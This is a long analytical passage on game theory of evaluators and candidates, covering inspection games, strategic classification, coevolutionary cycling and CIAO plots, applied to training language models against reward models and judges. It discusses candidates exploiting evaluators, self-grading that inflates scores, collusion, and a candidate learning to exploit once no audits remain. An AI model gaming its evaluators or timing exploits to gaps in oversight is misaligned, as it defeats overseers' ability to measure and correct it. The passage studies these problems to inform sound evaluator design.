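Only the second aim singles out the test the designer would choose. An evaluator rewarded for catching candidates out does best with a test that nobody can pass, and one rewarded for approving them does best with a test that nobody can fail. An evaluator rewarded for telling candidates apart earns the same reward for the right test as for its exact reverse.

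When the evaluator aims to catch the candidate out, the contest is zero-sum, since whatever one side gains the other loses. Hillis's parasites had this aim, and it did no harm because a correct sorting network can sort every possible input, so no test was unfair. *Analysis of a Pairwise Dominance Coevolutionary Algorithm And DefendIt* (Lehre, Hevia Fajardo and colleagues, 2023) gives a more recent training method. In its game, DefendIt, an attacker and a defender compete for ten resources over 40 time steps. Each side plans in advance when to try to seize each resource, and earns a resource's value for every step it holds that resource. As long as both sides stay within their budgets, their payoffs add up to the same total.

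Their algorithm repeatedly draws two pairs at random, each with one defender and one attacker. The first pair survives if its defender does at least as well against its attacker as the other defender would, and its attacker does at least as well against its defender as the other attacker would. Otherwise the second pair survives. Mutated copies of the survivors form the next generation.

Most evaluators are not in a zero-sum game with the candidate. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015) point out in *Strategic Classification* that when a good college admits a good student, both should gain. An evaluator that earns points only from failures, however, loses when a good candidate passes.

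To train an evaluator that predicts quality, developers of language models usually collect pairs of answers and ask people which they prefer. Wang and colleagues describe the standard approach, the Bradley-Terry model, which turns the scores of two answers into a probability that people prefer the first:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the predicted probability that a person prefers A is 0.73. Training adjusts the reward model to maximize the predicted probability of the choices people actually made. To let the evaluator adapt, the developers collect new comparisons of the latest candidate's answers and retrain the reward model, though repeated retraining has its own problems.

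This aim is the closest of the four to what the designer wants, but it has two weaknesses. The reward model learns what people prefer, which may differ from true quality. Its training error is also an average over many comparisons, so an exploit that appears in one comparison in a hundred hardly affects the error. Training therefore does little to correct for an exploit until the candidate uses it often.

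Jaśkowski and Krawiec's *Coordinate System Archive for Coevolution* presents a method for choosing tests that tell candidates apart. A test orders two candidates if one passes it and the other fails. The method starts with a base set of tests and repeatedly adds the test that orders the most pairs that no chosen test orders yet. It stops when the chosen tests order every pair of leading candidates that any available test can order.

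A test that n of N candidates pass orders n(N − n) pairs. With ten candidates, a test that half of them pass orders 25 pairs, a test that one passes orders 9, and a test that all or none pass orders 0. Scoring tests by this count directly guards against disengagement, because a test that everyone fails scores zero. However, the method assumes that passing is better than failing, so a flawed test that passes exploiters and fails honest candidates looks as informative as a good one.

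Approving is the easiest aim to give an evaluator by mistake. Suppose a single language model writes answers and grades them, and training adjusts all its weights to raise the average grade. It can raise the grade by writing better answers or by grading more generously, and grading generously is probably easier to learn. Once every answer gets the top grade, selection stops, however bad the answers are. A company that tries several judge models and keeps the one that gives its product the highest grades applies the same pressure more slowly. This aim also makes collusion more likely, because both sides gain from the same change.

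### The inspection game

Real evaluators rarely check everything, because checks take time and money. Game theorists study this problem with inspection games, which they have applied to tax audits, fare dodging and arms control.

Suppose the candidate gets a payoff of h, between 0 and 1, for honest work. For an exploit, it gets 1 if the evaluator doesn't check and 0 if it does. The evaluator loses c whenever it checks and gains d when it catches an exploit, with d larger than c. In each cell below, the candidate's payoff comes first.

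| | Evaluator checks | Evaluator does not check |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate works honestly | h, −c | h, 0 |
| Candidate uses an exploit | 0, d − c | 1, 0 |

No pair of fixed choices is stable, as *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) explains for a game of this form. If the evaluator always checks, the candidate does best to work honestly. The evaluator then loses c on checks that catch nothing, so it does better to stop checking. Once it stops, the candidate does better by using exploits than by working honestly, and once the candidate uses them, the evaluator does better to check again.

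The only equilibrium is therefore one in which both sides act at random, each at a rate that leaves the other with no reason to change. Let p be the probability of a check and q the probability of an exploit. An exploit pays 1 − p on average and honest work pays h, so the candidate is indifferent when

1 − p = h, which gives p = 1 − h

A check earns qd − c on average and no check earns 0, so the evaluator is indifferent when

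qd − c = 0, which gives q = c/d

With h = 0.6, c = 0.1 and d = 1, the evaluator checks 40% of the work and the candidate uses an exploit 10% of the time. If the two sides train against each other, their rates may cycle around these values instead of settling at them.

The candidate's reward for honest work, h, appears only in the formula for checking, so raising it leads to less checking but doesn't reduce gaming. Suppose the designer raises h from 0.6 to 0.8. At the old checking rate, an exploit is worth 0.6 and honest work 0.8, so the candidate stops using exploits. The evaluator's checks then find nothing, and it cuts back until it checks only 20% of the work. At that rate an exploit is also worth 0.8. Exploits then return until they make up 10% of the work, the same share as before, at which point checking becomes worthwhile again.

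The number of exploits that succeed actually rises, because the evaluator misses more of them.

| Payoffs | Checking rate | Exploit rate | Uncaught exploits, share of all work |
|---|---|---|---|
| h = 0.6, c = 0.1, d = 1 | 40% | 10% | 6% |
| h raised to 0.8 | 20% | 10% | 8% |
| c cut to 0.05 | 40% | 5% | 3% |
| d raised to 2 | 40% | 5% | 3% |

A designer can therefore reduce gaming at equilibrium by making checks use fewer resources or by rewarding the evaluator more for each catch. The political scientist Tsebelis (1990) similarly argued that, under a wide variety of conditions, harsher penalties have no effect on criminal behaviour at equilibrium.

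Weissing and Ostrom (1991) replied that this kind of result holds in some games and fails in others. It can fail here if the evaluator pays for honesty. Suppose the evaluator pays a bonus of 0.2 whenever a check finds honest work. Such a check then costs 0.3 instead of 0.1, so checking is worthwhile only if exploits are more common, and the equilibrium exploit rate rises from 10% to 25%. *Encouraging Compliance* (Nosenzo, Offerman and colleagues, 2014) reports the same prediction from standard theory, that bonuses for compliance encourage rule-breaking and fines deter it. The paper's experiment confirmed the prediction about fines.

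### People in the inspection game

The equilibrium is hard to play because each player has to set its rate according to the other's payoffs and ignore its own payoffs. *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making* (Rauhut and Junker, 2009) reports a laboratory experiment that tested whether people do this. Half of the 196 participants were inspectors, and the other half could steal from one another.

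A theft gained the thief 5 points and cost the victim 10. An inspection cost 5 points and earned 10 if it caught a thief. The penalty for getting caught was 6 points in half of the 30 rounds and 25 in the other half. Some sessions began with the mild penalty and others with the harsh one. The equilibrium has the same form as above, so theft should stay at 5/10 = 50% under both penalties, while inspections should fall from 5/6 = 83% under the mild penalty to 5/25 = 20% under the harsh one.

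Inspections fell under the harsh penalty, but by less than the theory predicts. Theft fell too, although the theory predicts no change. Under the mild penalty people inspected less and stole more than predicted, and under the harsh one they inspected more and stole less. Rauhut and Junker conclude that punishment deters people because their strategic reasoning is limited.

A candidate in training may well behave more like these participants than like the players in the theory. Under the selection rule, the share of exploits falls whenever they earn less than the average reward, regardless of the evaluator's costs. Raising the reward for honest work should therefore reduce gaming as long as the evaluator keeps checking at the old rate. If the evaluator adapts slowly, the reduction could last for a whole training run. The inspection game describes what happens once the evaluator has adapted.

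### More exploits than guards

So far there has been one kind of exploit, and every check has caught it. Real evaluators face many exploits, and a defence against one may do nothing about the rest. The following model is only an illustration, not a published result. Suppose there are k exploits, and for each piece of work the evaluator guards against m of them, which it picks at random. An exploit pays 1 if it is unguarded and 0 if it is guarded, so on average it pays

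1 − m/k

Honest work is the better choice only if h is higher than this. With ten exploits and three guards, h has to exceed 0.7. If the candidate discovers more exploits until there are 30, and the evaluator still has three guards, h has to exceed 0.9. A candidate that earns 0.6 from honest work would prefer exploits in both cases. To make it prefer honest work, the evaluator would have to guard more than 40% of the exploits, or at least 5 out of 10 or 13 out of 30. This 40% is the 1 − h from the inspection game, because m/k is the chance that the evaluator catches any particular exploit.

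All exploits are equally valuable in the model, which probably makes the evaluator's position look worse than it is. Suppose only two of the ten exploits are worth 1 and the other eight are worth 0.5. With h at 0.6, the eight weaker exploits are worse than honest work even when unguarded. A single guard that switches at random between the two strong exploits halves their average payoff to 0.5, so one guard is enough to make honest work the better choice, instead of five. The resources in DefendIt also differ in value, and a defender with a limited budget has to decide which ones to contest. That decision can be hard to make well. Lehre and colleagues prove that determining whether a strategy can reach a given payoff, even against a single fixed opponent, is NP-complete, which means that no known method is fast in every case.

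Random guarding is the best the evaluator can do if the exploits are equal and the candidate knows all of them. If the evaluator guards one exploit more than m/k of the time, it has to guard another less, and the candidate can switch to that one. In the extreme case, if the evaluator always guards the same three exploits, the candidate can use the other seven for a payoff of 1 without risk, and it games the evaluator as often as before. But a candidate early in training may have found only two exploits. An evaluator that tracks which exploits are in use, as Hillis's parasites did, then needs only two guards to stop it.

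The least realistic assumption is that h is fixed. The expected reward for honest work depends on how often the candidate can do the task. If it solves 60% of ordinary problems and 30% of hard ones, and each solution earns a reward of 1, then h is 0.6 on ordinary problems and 0.3 on hard ones. The evaluator would have to guard against at least 8 of 10 exploits for honest work to earn more than exploiting on the hard problems. Phi-4-mini's behaviour in Wu and Tang's experiment fits this pattern. Training can also raise h by making the candidate more skilled, so the evaluator may need fewer guards later, unless the candidate discovers exploits faster than it learns to do the task.

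Finally, each guard in the model covers one exploit, but some checks cover many. For example, Ackermann and colleagues' answer-matching rule gave no credit for decoration of any kind, including kinds nobody had thought of yet, which makes such a check more useful than guards against particular tricks.

### Who moves first

In the inspection game, each side chooses without knowing the other's choice. The outcome can change if the evaluator first announces a strategy and commits to it, and the candidate then responds. Economists call this a Stackelberg game. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) describes it as a natural fit for inspection because an inspector can announce a policy and keep to it. In training, the designer could commit the evaluator by fixing its checking rate for a whole run.

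von Stengel (2014), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, shows what the inspector can gain from this. Under certain conditions, it should commit to the same checking rate as in simultaneous play, but the other side now responds by obeying the rules all the time.

Whether those conditions hold depends on the evaluator's aim. The first case is an evaluator that predicts quality. It earns 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one, loses 0.1 for each check, and passes any work it doesn't check. A check always leads to the correct verdict, so checking earns 0.9, while passing work unchecked earns 1 − q on average. In simultaneous play, the exploit rate is therefore 10%, as before, and the evaluator earns 0.9 on average. If the evaluator instead commits to checking 40% of the work, or slightly more to break the tie, the candidate gains nothing from exploits and works honestly. The evaluator then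 earns 0.96, because it loses 0.1 on only 40% of the work.

An evaluator rewarded for catching exploits, as in the original game, would instead commit to checking slightly too little to deter them, so that there is always something to catch. If it checks 40% of the work and the candidate is honest, it loses 0.04 on average. If it checks just under 40%, the candidate uses an exploit every time, and the evaluator gains almost 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 on average.

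This difference does not appear under simultaneous play, because both evaluators face the same 10% exploit rate. Commitment would produce honesty in the original game only if the designer penalized the evaluator for each missed exploit by more than d(1 − h)/h, which is about 0.67 with these payoffs.

Commitment also requires the evaluator to keep running checks that find nothing. Once the candidate is honest, all the checks seem wasteful, so an update rule that cuts waste would remove them, and the exploits would return.

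In von Stengel's full game, the inspector also has to spread a few checks over a larger number of periods, and the other side can count how many are left. With two periods, one check, and a penalty as large as the gain from a successful violation, the inspector should check in the first period with probability 1/3. A probability of 1/2 would be too high, because using the only check leaves the second period unprotected. If the inspector commits to its schedule, the other side obeys the rules until the last check is gone, then starts to break them. A candidate that can tell when no audits are left could learn to do the same.

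### Strategic classification

Hardt and colleagues formally model an evaluator that commits first and has to judge quality. A Jury publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting people, and a Contestant, who sees the rule, may change his features before the Jury applies it. In their example, a school learns from its data that pupils do better when their parents own many books. If the school uses this to decide whom to admit, parents can improve their child's chances by filling an attic with books that nobody reads.

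Write x for the Contestant's original features and y for the features he presents. The published rule f gives 1 for acceptance and −1 for rejection, and t(x) is the correct verdict on the original features. The payoffs are

Jury: the probability that f(y) = t(x)
Contestant: the average of f(y) − cost(x, y)

Being accepted rather than rejected is worth 2 to the Contestant, so he changes his features only if the change gets him accepted and costs less than 2. The Jury looks for the rule that gives the most correct verdicts after he has responded to it.

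*The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020) gives an example in which people deserve acceptance if they have at least 50 marks, but the Jury should publish a cutoff of 52. Suppose marks are whole numbers and people find it worthwhile to fake up to two extra marks but not three. If the cutoff is 50, people with 48 or 49 marks raise them to 50 and the Jury wrongly accepts them. If the cutoff is 52, people with 50 or 51 marks raise them to 52, but those with 49 or fewer would have to fake at least three, so the Jury accepts everyone who deserves it and no one else.

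Some people in this example still inflate their marks, and those with 50 pay 1.8 for an acceptance that they already deserved, but the inflation no longer misleads the Jury. The Jury has to keep its cutoff at 52, because if it lowered the cutoff to 50, the people with 48 and 49 marks would start to cheat again. The lower cutoff could still look better, because once everyone has responded to the cutoff of 52, nobody shows 50 or 51 marks. A cutoff of 50 would therefore seem to give equally good verdicts with less trouble for the applicants.

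How hard it is to find the best rule depends on the costs of changing features. Hardt and colleagues give an efficient method for what they call separable costs, where the cost of a change is one number that depends on the new features minus another that depends on the old ones, or zero if the difference is negative. For example, going from 50 books to 100 costs whatever the extra 50 cost. They also prove that for costs in general, even getting close to the best rule is NP-hard. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that for finite populations, even finding a local optimum is among the hardest problems in a class called PLS, for which nobody knows an efficient general method. Both hardness results concern the worst case, so a good rule may still be easy to find in a particular case.

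The approach also needs an estimate of the costs, although a rough one may be enough. Hardt and colleagues tested their method on review spam from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. They modelled a spammer's cost as the revenue lost by changing a message. For instance, removing a link to malware defeats the purpose of the spam. Their classifier was more accurate than a standard one even when there was only a little gaming and the cost model was substantially wrong.

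They reject the alternative of keeping the rule secret as unreliable, because rules leak and outsiders can often work them out from the decisions. A candidate in reinforcement learning is especially well placed to do this, because it receives a score for every attempt. Randomness is more useful than secrecy here, because even if the candidate learns how often the evaluator guards each exploit, it can't predict which ones the evaluator will guard next.

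A designer who doesn't know how hard it is for people to game a rule can try to learn this from how they respond. In *Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences* (2017), people arrive one at a time, and the learner knows neither their true features nor how hard it is for them to change the features it sees. The paper measures the learner's performance by its Stackelberg regret, the gap between its average loss and the average loss of the best fixed rule, taking into account how people would have responded to that rule.

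The marks example shows why the final condition matters so much. Suppose the Jury has used a cutoff of 50 and looks back at the marks people showed. Had the cutoff been 52, the deserving people who showed 50 or 51 would have raised their marks to 52, and the Jury would have made no mistakes. But if the Jury treats the old marks as given, a cutoff of 52 seems to reject those people. A designer who tests a stricter grader on old outputs can reject a good rule for the same reason.

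If the people being evaluated come from a fixed distribution, a learner whose Stackelberg regret shrinks to zero ends up at the equilibrium of the game in which it commits first. But as a candidate in training discovers easier exploits, the effort it needs to game the evaluator changes while the evaluator is still trying to estimate that effort.

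## Cycling, and how to tell it from progress

A candidate and an evaluator can keep responding to each other forever without either improving. In the smallest example, the candidate has no honest option and must choose between two exploits, both worthless to the designer. The evaluator can guard against only one exploit at a time. The candidate earns 1 if its exploit is unguarded and 0 otherwise, and the evaluator earns 1 for each exploit it catches.

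### Two exploits and one guard

Let x be the share of candidates that use exploit 1 and y the share of evaluators that guard against it. Exploit 1 then pays 1 − y and exploit 2 pays y, so the candidates' average score is x(1 − y) + (1 − x)y. Exploit 1 beats that average by (1 − x)(1 − 2y), and the selection rule multiplies this margin by x. The evaluators follow the same rule, with a payoff of x for guarding against exploit 1 and 1 − x for guarding against exploit 2. If the rounds of selection are very short, the shares change smoothly, at the rates

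ẋ = x(1 − x)(1 − 2y)
ẏ = y(1 − y)(2x − 1)

Exploit 1 spreads while fewer than half of the evaluators guard against it, and guarding against it spreads while more than half of the candidates use it. The equilibrium is where both shares are one half, and neither changes.

To find out whether the shares approach that equilibrium, take the product x(1 − x)y(1 − y). In proportion to its size, the factor x(1 − x) grows at the rate (1 − 2x)(1 − 2y), and the factor y(1 − y) grows at the rate (2x − 1)(1 − 2y). These rates are equal and opposite, so the product stays constant. It is 1/16 at the equilibrium and smaller everywhere else, which means that shares starting anywhere else can never get there. As long as both exploits and both guards are present at the start, the shares circle the equilibrium on a closed loop. From x = 0.8 and y = 0.5, where the product is 0.04, one turn goes like this:

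| Share using exploit 1 | Share guarding against it | Candidates' average score | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.28 | 0.72 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.72 | 0.28 | 0.6 | 0 |

The score rises from 0.4 to 0.6 twice in every cycle, though nothing of value happens. The evaluator moves the gaming from exploit 1 to exploit 2, and later back again. A designer who tracked only exploit 1 would see its use fall from 80% to 20% as the guards responded, and might well mistake that for success.

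Making the evaluator adapt faster doesn't stop the cycle. If it adapts r times as fast as the candidate, the constant product becomes [x(1 − x)]ʳy(1 − y). The loop changes shape and each turn takes less time, but the shares still never converge to the equilibrium. An evaluator rewarded for correct verdicts would follow the same loop as one rewarded for catching candidates, because both exploits are worthless and every catch is therefore a correct verdict. The cycle arises because the evaluator can guard against only one exploit at a time.

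Adding an honest option gives the inspection game, which also cycles under the same continuous rule. With the payoffs used earlier (h = 0.6, c = 0.1, d = 1), the rates circle the equilibrium of 40% checking and 10% exploits. If the evaluator is checking 40% of the work when the exploit rate is 30%, then half a cycle later it is again checking 40%, but the exploit rate is about 1.4%. The exploit rate averages exactly 10% over a full cycle, because the checking rate ends where it began, so the gains from checking must cancel the losses. Here the adapting evaluator does keep the average level of gaming fixed, but an audit at the wrong moment would find almost none.

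### Why finite steps make it worse

Real training moves in steps. Consider the plainest zero-sum game, in which one side picks a number x to make the product xy small and the other picks y to make it large. The equilibrium is at x = 0 and y = 0. If both sides take gradient steps of size 0.1 at the same time, then

new x = x − 0.1y
new y = y + 0.1x

From (1, 0) the pair goes to (1, 0.1) and then to (0.99, 0.2). Each step is at right angles to the line from the pair to the equilibrium, so by Pythagoras the squared distance grows by a factor of 1 + 0.1² = 1.01. After 100 steps the distance has grown by a factor of 1.01⁵⁰, or about 1.64. Smaller steps slow the spiral but don't reverse it. For the same total step size, 200 steps of 0.05 multiply the distance by 1.28, and 1,000 steps of 0.01 multiply it by 1.05. Some other update rules do damp the spiral.

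This is close to what happens with the two exploits, where the candidates' average score equals ½ − 2(x − ½)(y − ½). Near the equilibrium, this is the same game in different units. But shares must stay between 0 and 1, so the spiral runs into those limits. Almost all candidates then use one exploit, and later almost all use the other. In a finite population, a very small share soon reaches zero, and the behaviour disappears until mutation or exploration reintroduces it.

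Two theorems from 2018 show how general this is. In *Cycles in Adversarial Regularized Learning*, Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras studied a family of methods called follow-the-regularized-leader. Each side adds up what every strategy would have earned so far and favours those with the highest totals, while a penalty stops it from relying on a single strategy. In continuous time, the selection rule belongs to this family. They proved that, from almost every starting point, play returns arbitrarily close to where it began, infinitely often. The theorem requires a zero-sum game, continuous time, and an equilibrium in which both sides use all of their strategies, but the two sides may use different penalties. With more than two strategies on each side, the path need not be a simple loop, so the returns may come at irregular intervals, which matters when trying to detect them.

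In *Multiplicative Weights Update in Zero-Sum Games*, Bailey and Piliouras studied finite steps. Their main method multiplies each strategy's probability by a factor that grows with its payoff, then rescales the probabilities. They proved that in a zero-sum game whose equilibrium uses every strategy, the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the equilibrium never shrinks and play drifts towards the edges. Both results hold even if the steps get smaller over time. In other games, strategies that appear in no equilibrium die out, and the outward drift continues among the rest.

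The theorems' conditions leave room to prevent cycling. If an exact check that is always on gives honest work a higher reward than every exploit, whatever else the evaluator does, the exploits die out and can't alternate. Both theorems also assume that each side knows the reward for every strategy, whereas a candidate in training estimates these rewards from samples and keeps finding new strategies. The theorems show that a designer can't assume convergence, but not that every actual training run cycles.

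### Intransitivity and forgetting

The two-exploit loop comes from a circle of victories in which exploit 1 beats a guard on exploit 2, a guard on exploit 1 beats exploit 1, exploit 2 beats a guard on exploit 1, and a guard on exploit 2 beats exploit 2. Simione and Nolfi (2019), in *Long-Term Progress and Behavior Complexification in Competitive Co-Evolution*, describe the same four-step circle for predators and prey and call it the most common outcome of competitive coevolution. This circular pattern, called intransitivity, can also occur within one population. Male side-blotched lizards come in three types, and according to Cartlidge and Bullock (2004), in *Unpicking Tartan CIAO Plots*, the aggressive orange-throated males overpower the blue-throated ones, which guard their mates successfully against yellow-throated "sneakers". The sneakers do well against the orange-throated males, whose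 territories are too large to watch. *Experimental Evolution*, an eLife article, reports that Buskirk and colleagues were the first to show types related in this way replacing one another within a single lineage.

In most experiments nobody can measure a player's true quality, so nobody can tell what happens to it when A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Watson and Pollack (2001), in *Coevolutionary Dynamics in a Minimal Substrate*, solved this by inventing games in which each player is one or more numbers. A player's true quality is the size of its numbers, which the experimenter can read at any time, while selection depends only on who beat whom.

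In the simplest game described in Noble's lecture *Co-evolutionary Design II*, each player is a whole number from 0 to 100 and the larger number wins. Two populations of 25 evolved against each other. Both climbed to the maximum when each player met 15 members of the other population, but they disengaged from time to time when each player met only one opponent.

Next, each player became a list of ten numbers, and the two players compared only the number on which they differed most. Populations then specialised in a few numbers at a time, and no all-rounders evolved. This happened because a newcomer that is 3 points better on one number and 2 points worse on each of the other nine wins the comparison, although its total is 15 points lower. Coevolving populations lose abilities in this way because an ability that current opponents don't test has no effect on the score, so selection does nothing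 to preserve it.

In the third game the players compared the number on which they were most alike, which makes the game intransitive. Funes and Pujals, in *Dynamic Properties of Minimal Algorithms for Coevolution*, give an example with two numbers per player:

| Contest | Gap on first number | Gap on second number | Winner | Totals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) against (−1, 2) | 1 | 2 | (0, 0), on the first | 0 against 1 |
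| (−1, 2) against (2, 1) | 3 | 1 | (−1, 2), on the second | 1 against 3 |
| (2, 1) against (0, 0) | 2 | 1 | (2, 1), on the second | 3 against 0 |

The player with the lower total wins two of the three contests. A population that starts at (2, 1) can therefore be replaced by (−1, 2), which can be replaced by (0, 0), so two wins in a row lower the total from 3 to 0. Noble reports that intransitivity could lower true quality in Watson and Pollack's runs, and that random drift was not the cause. Selection was working properly, but the score it acted on favored lower-quality players.

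Funes and Pujals analysed mathematically when this happens. They studied the simplest coevolutionary algorithm they could think of, which has one player described by two numbers. The algorithm makes a small random change to the player and keeps the changed version if it beats the current one. They considered games in which the result depends only on the difference between the two players. In these games, the region of winning changes has the same shape around every player. The player drifts towards that region's centre of mass, at an average speed proportional to the distance between them.

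Intransitivity slows progress in Watson and Pollack's game but doesn't stop it. Half of the winning changes raise both numbers, and the other half lower their total, but the gains are larger than the losses. If the changes are spread evenly over a disc, both numbers rise at about 41% of the speed they would reach if the higher total always won.

Other games have worse results, even though each version still beats the one before it. If the winning changes form three equal wedges, spaced evenly around the player with losing wedges between them, their centre of mass is at the player itself, and the player wanders at random forever. If two wide winning wedges lie on either side of a narrow losing one, steps to the left and right average out to a step straight ahead, into the losing wedge. The chance that the original player would beat the latest version then approaches certainty.

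Picking the winner of a tournament among many changed versions solves the player's problem in the second kind of game, but it doesn't prevent random wandering. Funes and Pujals aren't much worried by the wandering because it requires a perfectly balanced game, and a randomly chosen game has zero probability of being perfectly balanced. This argument is less reassuring when the game is a scoring scheme. Many schemes have a maximum score, and every exploit that fools the evaluator completely earns it, so exact ties between exploits are easy to produce.

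Their positive result also depends on the numbers having no upper limit. With a limit, a corner of the space can hold a player that beats every other, and the algorithm approaches that corner but never settles there. Near the corner, most improvements fall outside the space, and the remaining winning changes move the player sideways, away from the corner. Watson and Pollack's numbers had a limit, which may partly explain why their populations did worse than the theory suggests. But they also evolved two populations with ten numbers per player, which the proofs don't cover.

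### Three claims of progress

"The candidates are getting better" can mean several things, and Miconi (2007), in *The Road to Everywhere*, a doctoral thesis on artificial evolution, traces much of the confusion about coevolution to that ambiguity. Miconi and Channon, in *The N-Strikes-Out Algorithm*, define three kinds of progress:

- Local progress: newer candidates do better than their immediate predecessors against the current opponents.
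- Historical progress: newer candidates do better than their predecessors against the opponents' ancestors.
- Global progress: newer candidates do better than their predecessors against every possible opponent, including those they have never met.

Selection acts only on local progress, which occurs throughout the two-exploit loop because whichever exploit gets more reward from the current guards is always spreading. But the loop makes no historical progress, because after a full cycle the candidates are exactly what they were at the start.

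Historical progress doesn't guarantee global progress either. Miconi and Channon cite an experiment by Nolfi and Floreano in which robots evolved against an archive of all past champions and got better at beating them. But in the more complex settings, these robots lost to robots that had evolved without the archive.

Even global progress is only progress in the score. A candidate that had learned to fool every possible judge would have made the most global progress possible and could still be useless. For sorting networks, global progress is real improvement, because a network that passes every possible test sorts correctly. But when the evaluators share a flaw, a candidate can make global progress without becoming more useful, and only a measure from outside the contest can show this.

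Simione and Nolfi's experiment shows that agents' scores against current opponents can fall even as the agents improve. They evolved simulated predator and prey robots for 150,000 generations, with 80 robots on each side and five repetitions. In their new method, a few predators trained against ten prey at a time, and a newly evolved predator had to do well against all 80 to enter the population. The prey evolved in the same way. The predators' score against current prey fell over the run. But when they tested predators from different generations against the prey of generation 150,000, later predators did significantly better than earlier ones, up to about generation 80,000. The improving predators' score had fallen because the prey improved faster.

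They also ran an ordinary version in which every robot trained against every opponent. It produced neither historical nor global progress. Only one of the 28 entries in their table of global progress for this version shows a significant gain, which could easily be due to chance.

Simione and Nolfi measured historical progress differently from Miconi. They compared one generation of predators' score against old prey with its score against current prey. Predators of generation 150,000 scored about 0.6 against prey of generation 10,000 and 0.25 against prey of their own generation. The gap shows that the prey had become harder to catch, but not that the predators had become better hunters, since the same predators produced both scores. Measuring a change in the predators requires keeping the prey fixed, as Simione and Nolfi did in their test of global progress.

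### Current champions against ancestral opponents

The standard way to look for historical progress is the CIAO plot ("current individual versus ancestral opponent"), which Dave Cliff and Geoffrey Miller proposed in 1995. The experimenter saves the best individual of each generation on both sides. After the run, each saved champion of one side plays the other side's champions from its own generation and every earlier one, and the experimenter plots the results on a grid shaded by the margin of victory. The saved opponents serve only for measurement, so they don't affect the evolution. Developers who keep every version of a model and every version of its judge could make the same grid.

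If the champions keep improving, they beat their opponents' older ancestors by more than the recent ones, and the shading changes smoothly across the grid. A regular cycle produces diagonal bands. The two-exploit loop shows where the bands come from. Take the candidates at the moment when 20% use exploit 1, and let them face guards from earlier in the loop:

| Guards from | Share guarding against exploit 1 | Candidates' score |
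|---|---|---|
| Now | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| A quarter of a turn ago | 0.8 | 0.68 |
| Half a turn ago | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| Three quarters of a turn ago | 0.2 | 0.32 |
| A full turn ago | 0.5 | 0.50 |

An experimenter who tested these candidates only against recent guards would conclude that they had improved. Guards from further back would beat them.

Cartlidge and Bullock found that published plots seldom look like either ideal. Of the 22 they found, 8 showed progress, 4 showed no progress, and 10 were what they call tartan, a patchwork of irregular blocks and stripes. None had regular bands. Some researchers had taken tartan as a sign of cycling, so Cartlidge and Bullock tested that interpretation on rock-paper-scissors, where they knew what was happening.

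In the first experiment, two populations of 20 players evolved, with genes that were the probabilities of playing each move. Both populations went through the expected cycle about every 40 generations, and the plot had diagonal bands, which became very clear after image processing. The second experiment replaced the probabilities with small machines that chose each move according to the opponent's last one. Most mutations to these machines have either no effect or a drastic one, so the populations stayed the same for a while and then changed suddenly. They still cycled, but irregularly, and the plot had a tartan pattern.

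Finally, they ran the same machines with selection switched off, so that every player had the same chance of reproducing regardless of its score. The populations were now drifting at random rather than cycling, but the plot was tartan again. A tartan plot therefore doesn't show whether two populations are cycling or drifting independently of each other.

A record of when each side changed did separate the two cases. Cartlidge and Bullock marked every generation in which population B's champion mostly played rock and every generation in which population A's champion mostly played paper. With selection on, rock in B always led to paper in A, although on two of eight occasions A turned to paper without it. With selection off, the marks came in no order, and the state of one population did not help predict the state of the other. Each of these results comes from one run that they present as typical.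 The method also requires knowing in advance which moves counter which, and this may be hard to establish for a language model and its judge.

A fuller grid lets champions play opponents from later generations as well as earlier ones. In *Analysing co-evolution among artificial 3D creatures*, Miconi and Channon made one for simulated creatures that fight over a cube. A creature's score depends on how much closer to the cube it finishes than its rival. They used every tenth generation of a 500-generation run, which cut the number of contests by a factor of 100 and made the grid easier to read.

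The grid shows an example of forgetting. Around generation 110, population 2 had a champion that could have beaten every sampled champion that population 1 ever produced. But selection only measured performance against the current rival, and a newcomer replaced this champion by finishing slightly closer to the cube against that rival. Population 1 then evolved a counter to the newcomer and took the lead, although population 2 had already found and discarded a creature that could have beaten that counter.

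### Opponents from other runs

All the champions in such a grid come from the same run. Miconi and Channon compare testing a champion against them to testing a student on the exercises used in class, and propose bringing in opponents from independent runs. They tried this with the four populations from two runs, giving each champion up to 150 opponents to beat.

The rankings changed in the wider test. A perfect record against the opponents a champion evolved with may only mean that those opponents were weak. In one run, several champions of one population had such records, but some of them beat nearly everybody in the wider test while others did much worse. In the other run, a few champions of one population also had perfect records, yet that population did worse overall than one in which no champion had one.

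The test isn't perfect. Two runs are very few, and the total of 150 suggests that a third of the opponents still came from the champion's own run. Independent runs also tend to share their algorithm, their starting conditions and the ways their players can vary, so they can share a blind spot. Judges trained separately on the same human ratings would have that problem too. Still, if a candidate has merely adapted to one opponent's quirks, there is no particular reason to expect it to do well against an unfamiliar one, and records from a single run can't rule out that kind of adaptation.

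### An attacker, four defenders and an oscillating curve

These distinctions are useful when reading newer work, such as Hill's *Co-Evolving Complexity* (2025). In his game, four defenders on a board with ten lanes try to survive as long as possible. An attacker spends energy on enemy units and chooses the lane, health, speed, range and other traits of each. The game ends when a unit gets past the defenders or a defender dies. Hill trained both sides at the same time by reinforcement learning for 500 games, and repeated the training 100 times.

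He reports that the defenders' survival time rose overall but with large oscillations. He reads the dips as moments when the attacker discovered a new tactic and the recoveries as the defenders' answers, and he calls this pattern a hallmark of an arms race. The published curve is a drawing of the typical pattern, not data from a run, so nobody can check whether the dips coincide with changes in tactics. Even a real curve would show only how long the defenders lasted against the attacker they faced at the time. The score also oscillates in the two-exploit loop, where there is no progress, and noise or drift could produce dips too. The upward trend could mean that the defenders got better or that the attacker got worse.

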